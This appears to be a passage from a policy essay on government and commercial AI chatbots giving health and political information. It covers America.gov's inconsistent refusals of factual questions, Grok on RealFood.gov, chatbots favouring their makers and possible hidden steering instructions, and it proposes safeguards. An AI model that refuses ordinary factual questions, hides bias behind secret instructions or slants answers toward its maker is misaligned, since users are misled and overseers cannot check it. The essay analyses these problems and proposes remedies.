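AI could also help to find mistakes, because it can compare far more studies than any person has time to read. In 1986 the forecast about caesium relied on research into clay, but the farms were on peat. An AI that checked the forecast against the studies behind it could have pointed this out in June, before farmers held on to their lambs. An AI could also have listed the unfavourable diet trials that reviewers tended not to cite. But scientists had studied only the physical properties of peat, not its chemistry, so an AI couldn't have learned from the literature how caesium behaves in it, and somebody would still have had to measure the caesium in the sheep.

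A correction also has to be believable. Wynne found that the scientists' unqualified assurances, and their failure to admit a serious mistake, made the farmers less likely to believe them on other questions too, including whether the caesium had come from Chernobyl or from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. A chatbot that had overstated the old consensus would also have trouble getting people to believe its correction. If it had instead explained how strong the evidence was, it could change its advice without seeming to contradict itself.

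Whether AI helps overall depends on how much it delays the discovery of mistakes and how much it speeds up their correction. Suppose a false belief lasts ten years before a study exposes it, then fades steadily over another eight. If we count each fading year as half a year, that equals 14 years of full belief. If AI cuts the fading period to one year, it helps overall unless it delays the discovery by more than three and a half years. But if it also persuades 20% more people to hold the belief, a delay of about 14 months cancels the benefit.

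### What to measure

Researchers could estimate the delay by randomly assigning people starting a new medicine to a persuasive chatbot, a chatbot that only answers questions, or a leaflet. They could then check who had a reaction and what share of those people reported it without prompting. Common reactions such as fever would be easiest to study, since rare ones would require far more patients. Researchers could also offer everyone a place in a clinical trial and compare how many in each group accepted.

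To estimate how quickly a chatbot changes its answers after the evidence changes, researchers would need its operator to log each claim it made, along with the date, its confidence and its sources. The log should also show which model and instructions were in use. Researchers could start with past cases, such as the new hormone labels. They would also have to find out whether people who had heard the old answer ever heard the new one, since some may never ask again.

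Whoever keeps the logs should count how often users describe something that contradicts the advice, and how many of those accounts reach a person who can investigate. A farmer's warning about fences can't lead to a correction if it stays in a chat history. Patients would have to agree before anyone passed on their medical details.

Qiu and colleagues say AI companies are in the best position to study the feedback loop because they can randomise what users see and follow them for a long time. Outside researchers could instead recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either group would have to measure whether beliefs became more accurate as well as more alike. An agency planning to use AI persuasion would also have to start measuring before launch, because once nearly everyone uses the chatbot, few people will be left to compare them with.

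## Concentrated influence over what people believe

An agency that can change its chatbot's answer for every user in a day can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. The harm depends on how concentrated the chatbot's influence is. Influence is more concentrated when more people use a source, fewer parties control it, and its answers are more alike. A source can be high on one measure and low on another. Wikipedia has a huge readership, but thousands of volunteers write it. A search engine may have billions of users and a single owner, but the pages it lists often contradict one another. A popular chatbot also has a single owner, and it usually gives each user one answer instead of a list.

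### How many people ask AI about health

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that one-third of Americans turn to chatbots for medical guidance, citing KFF. In April, it had reported one in four, citing the West Health-Gallup Center, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 5,600 people. Younger people were more likely to have asked AI about health in the previous 30 days. The two figures may differ because of how the pollsters worded their questions, so the gap isn't evidence that use grew between April and June.

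Some people act on what chatbots tell them. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites an estimate from the same Gallup research that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a health care provider because of a chatbot's advice. A quarter of American adults is roughly 67 million people, so that would be about one user in five. Many of them were probably right to stay at home, since a good chatbot should tell someone with a cold that it will pass. But if a widely used chatbot were wrong about when a symptom is serious, many people could miss treatment because of the same error.

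### Three sources or one

Suppose three sources each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who consults all three and believes the majority will be wrong only when at least two of them are. All three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1³), and exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of questions. If everyone relies on the same source instead, they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions.

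An error rate of 10% is realistic for older models. Marcos Fernández-Pichel, who compared LLMs with search engines on common health questions, said in Vaccines Today's *Top marks for AI in tackling vaccine myths* that around 10% to 15% of LLM answers were inaccurate. Today's models are probably better, but the majority answer from three models is still more accurate than one model's answer at any error rate below half. At 2%, for example, the majority would be wrong on about 0.12% of questions.

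Few people consult three sources, but they can still be protected if different people use different ones. Suppose a town's parents are evenly divided among three chatbots. Each chatbot has an independent 10% chance of wrongly advising against the measles vaccine, and 12% of the parents who get that advice follow it. Measles spreads easily once fewer than about 95% of people are immune. If one chatbot is wrong, 4% of the children go unvaccinated and the town is still protected. If two are wrong, 8% go unvaccinated and the town loses its protection. The chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. If every parent uses the same chatbot, there is a 10% chance that 12% of the children go unvaccinated. The expected number of unvaccinated children is the same either way, but an outbreak is more than three times as likely when everyone uses one chatbot.

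One very good source can still be better than three mediocre ones. A chatbot that was wrong on 1% of questions would be wrong less often than the majority of the three, which would be wrong on 2.8%. But if people used only that chatbot, they would have nothing to compare its answers with, and its mistakes could last longer.

Rival chatbots are also less independent than in this calculation, because companies train them on much of the same published text. Their errors are therefore correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose a shared cause, such as a mistaken textbook, makes all three chatbots wrong on 5% of questions, and independent mistakes bring each one's total to 10%. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of questions instead of 2.8%.

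Agreement between chatbots is therefore less reassuring than it feels. AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* quotes someone who feels "a little bit more secure" about an answer when two sources agree. When two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. With the shared textbook, they are wrong about 5.8% of the time. The *BMJ Open* auditors could measure how often real chatbots give the same wrong answer, using the answers they collected from five chatbots.

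### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find federal information and services. It promises answers "only from official government sources" (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). The chatbot runs on two companies' models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

The America.gov chatbot's first answers repeatedly contradicted President Trump. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the chatbot found nothing in official sources to show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. Asked about a third term for Trump, it cited the constitutional ban on electing anyone president more than twice. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, though Trump has called climate change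 a hoax.

The chatbot also corrected Trump on vaccines. At an event with Kennedy in August, he had claimed that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the chatbot replied that the country has no such requirement and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians. It added that combination vaccines protect against several diseases with fewer injections.

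The chatbot stopped giving some of these answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When AP reporters asked again about the 2020 election, it said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. Legum found that in the morning it used official data to show that grocery prices had not fallen sharply, but in the afternoon it refused to answer the question. By the evening it was answering such questions again.

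The chatbot's answers were just as inconsistent the next day. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 a.m. the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers too. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to discuss election fraud that day but still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

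Legum blamed the administration, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question that sounds political may be so close to the limit of what the model will discuss that the model answers or declines at random. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance might be the explanation but said the site's restrictions could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

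The pattern fits a broad instruction to avoid politics better than a deliberate effort to protect Trump, because many of the embarrassing answers returned within hours. But nobody outside the project can check which explanation is right. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions.

A refusal does less harm than a false answer, but it still affects what people learn. A government that disliked the expert consensus on a risk could class the subject as political instead of making its chatbot deny the consensus. People who relied on the chatbot would then get no answer.

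### When officials write the sources

Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs as health secretary.

On the day the site launched, Kennedy told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI could "free us from medical tyranny". He said it could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor could, and that officials who tell people to trust the experts would never dominate them again. Two of the doctors quoted in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) expect something different. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, said AI gives patients medical expertise because it draws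 together the medical literature. Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but thinks it will mostly reinforce what medical professionals recommend.

Kennedy is right that people can use AI to check what officials tell them, as America.gov's answer about the 72 jabs showed. Emanuel's reply is also right about a general chatbot that draws on the whole medical literature, but it is less convincing about a chatbot limited to official sources, because officials can rewrite those sources.

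They have already done so on autism. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* says health agencies have spread the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". CDC promises an update once the health department has assessed the causes of autism, including "potential causal links". *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, August 2026) reported that Kennedy's closed-door research had yet to produce evidence linking autism to childhood vaccines.

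A chatbot that relied on this page could summarise it accurately and still leave the mother in Pennsylvania thinking that scientists regard the question as open, even if no one had changed the chatbot's instructions. A general chatbot that also drew on the Danish study and the medical societies, which have broken with the CDC over childhood vaccines, would be more likely to tell her what researchers think.

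### RealFood.gov and the order on "woke AI"

RealFood.gov, the administration's website for its 2026 dietary guidelines, sent people's nutrition questions to Grok. The group that later organised Kennedy's summit paid for a Super Bowl advertisement promoting the site, featuring the boxer Mike Tyson.

Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) reports that the site invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food." After the outlet's reporters sent questions, the word "Grok" became "AI", but the link still led to Grok. Visitors could ask only a few questions before having to sign up. Officials didn't answer specific questions about whether there was a contract, why they had chosen Grok, or what safeguards would keep its answers accurate. One White House official said people were welcome to use any AI model. Donald Moynihan, who studies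 public policy, said the arrangement used public trust in government to win customers for Musk.

Yet IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that when someone asked Grok whether good research supported the new food pyramid, it answered that the pyramid's emphasis on saturated fats and animal proteins "contradicts longstanding evidence". Most nutrition researchers hold a similar view. The government had sent people to a model it didn't fully control, which in this case left them better informed.

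But Grok's maker, xAI, did control it. In the summer of 2025, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI later removed instructions telling it to be "politically incorrect". People noticed because the posts were grotesque. An instruction to play down one side effect, or to describe a risk as more disputed than it is, could affect just as many answers without anyone noticing.

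The government can also pressure the companies as a customer. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. It requires LLMs that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Both requirements are reasonable, but somebody has to decide what counts as ideology. An administration whose president calls climate change a hoax could decide that the scientists' view of it is ideological. A company that wanted federal contracts might then change its model for everyone, because keeping a separate version for the government costs money. Nextgov/FCW notes that experts have worried the order could chill free speech.

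So far, America.gov's answers give little support to the worry that the order makes models repeat the president's views. More than a year after he signed it, two commercial models used by the government still attributed global warming to human activity. These answers don't rule out milder effects, such as companies telling their models to avoid a subject.

### When the subject is AI itself

AI companies have a stake in what people believe about the risks of AI. Someone may ask a chatbot whether chatbots are safe, and its maker loses a customer if the answer discourages them from using it.

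Medical advice is already an example. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both offer health chatbots, helped sponsor Kennedy's summit. Perrone reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many got speaking slots on panels with senior health officials. Kennedy told the audience that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI, according to *Whopper of the Week* (2026) by Defend Public Health, an advocacy group that opposes Kennedy's view.

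Altman could be right even though his company would profit. Perrone describes several recent studies in which AI alone did better than doctors on critical decisions. But in those studies, the AI mostly worked from detailed written cases. When researchers watched patients use chatbots, the patients often left out information the AI needed, and the chatbots often mixed good advice with bad. Experts disagree about how soon AI could take over decisions from doctors, so a company's chatbot shouldn't present its maker's opinion as settled.

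Experts disagree even more about whether advanced AI could escape human control. According to The Straits Times, some technology executives have urged a slowdown for safety, while Trump dismisses such concerns as a conspiracy to undermine American growth. Playing down the danger could help an AI company avoid regulation, but playing it up could make its product seem more powerful or bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. So readers can't correct for bias by assuming that every AI company will understate the risk.

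There is no consensus on that question for an AI to move people toward. A chatbot can explain what the main groups of researchers think and why, and mention that its maker has a stake in the answer. Its answers needn't always favor its maker. When Nextgov/FCW asked Grok why it was on the nutrition website, Grok's answer included the point that the placement "subtly boosts an administration-friendly company". One frank answer proves little, but outsiders could test whether chatbots favor their makers by asking each company's chatbot the same questions about its own maker and the maker's rivals.

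### Is this worse than television and search?

Supporters of using AI to inform people can reply that influence over beliefs was concentrated long before chatbots. For decades, most Americans got their television news from three networks, and one company now handles most web searches. Chatbots have competitors, so someone who distrusts Grok can easily switch to ChatGPT. LLMs can also be more useful than the sources they replace. Fernández-Pichel found that they often gave more focused answers to health questions than search engines, whose results tend to be cluttered.

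A television network's mistakes were easier to catch than a chatbot's. Everyone saw the same broadcast, so a rival or an angry viewer could point to what the presenter had said, whereas a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. Axios staff in different states found out how much America.gov's answers varied by comparing the ones they received.

Competition helps only with faults that customers can see. People notice when a chatbot is slow or refuses to help, and they can switch. They are much less likely to notice a wrong answer about a vaccine, because they didn't know the answer when they asked. If rival chatbots were trained on the same mistaken textbook, comparing their answers won't reveal its errors either.

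The supporters' best argument is that if careful companies and agencies stop informing people about risks, less careful ones will do it instead. In a test published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, even the most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half, according to the April report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Companies have since updated many of those models, but the wide range of results shows that it matters which chatbot people use. If a reliable chatbot refuses to answer a worried parent, the parent may well ask a less reliable one.

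That is a strong reason to answer questions well, but a much weaker reason to persuade people who haven't asked, because someone who isn't looking for an answer won't go to a worse chatbot to get one. They may still come across bad information elsewhere, but an agency can respond by publishing good information openly.

### Four safeguards

Possible safeguards include publishing a chatbot's instructions, having outsiders audit it, using several suppliers, and keeping it separate from the government. The table applies them to America.gov.

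| Safeguard | What it would have added | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of instructions | A record of any changes on 29 and 30 September | Bias from training or from the official sources |
| Outside audit | Measurements of how often the chatbot refused each question | Mistakes the auditors share |
| Several suppliers | Little, since it already had two | Anything the suppliers have in common |
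| Separation from government | Instructions and sources chosen by people the president can't dismiss | The interests of the companies and of the people choosing |

Disclosure is the easiest of the four and should come first. If the operator had published the instruction to avoid political commentary, people would have known why the chatbot refused, and a dated history of changes would have shown whether anyone added the instruction during the launch. The operator should also publish the list of sources, since rewriting a CDC page can change an answer as much as rewriting an instruction. Because people could use published instructions to get round a chatbot's safety rules, an operator could keep a few security details private and still publish everything about how the chatbot handles health, science and politics.

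An audit shows what a chatbot does, but it takes more than a few reporters asking questions. Suppose a chatbot refuses a question half the time by chance. Four people who each ask once will all get refusals one time in 16, and might wrongly conclude that someone has blocked the answer. Twenty refusals in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million. Auditors would have to spread their questions over days, because America.gov can reuse stored answers for up to two hours, and twenty people asking within that time might all see the same one. They would also need experts who can judge the answers without relying on the chatbot's sources.

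Using several suppliers protects people only if their chatbots can give different answers. Gemini and Grok come from competing companies, but on America.gov they both rely on official sources, so an error in those sources can appear in both chatbots' answers. An agency would protect people better by offering two chatbots that used different sources, one of them perhaps run by a medical society, and linking each one's answer to the other's. Parents could then see where the two disagreed, which would be more useful than a single answer that left the disagreement out.

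Separation from government matters most for a chatbot that tries to change beliefs. A publicly funded independent body could run the chatbot, with members serving fixed terms. The law would have to protect them from dismissal, or a new health secretary could replace them all, as Kennedy did with the CDC's vaccine advisers. Separation might also make the chatbot more effective, since people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot favours the other party. But the company that supplies the model would still have influence, so the body would still need to publish the chatbot's instructions and submit to audits.

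A government could still run its own chatbot for questions it has the authority to answer, such as how to enrol in Medicare or which vaccines a state requires for school. If someone asked that chatbot whether a vaccine causes autism, it could give the independent body's answer and name the body. If the administration disagreed, the chatbot could add the administration's view, labelled as such.
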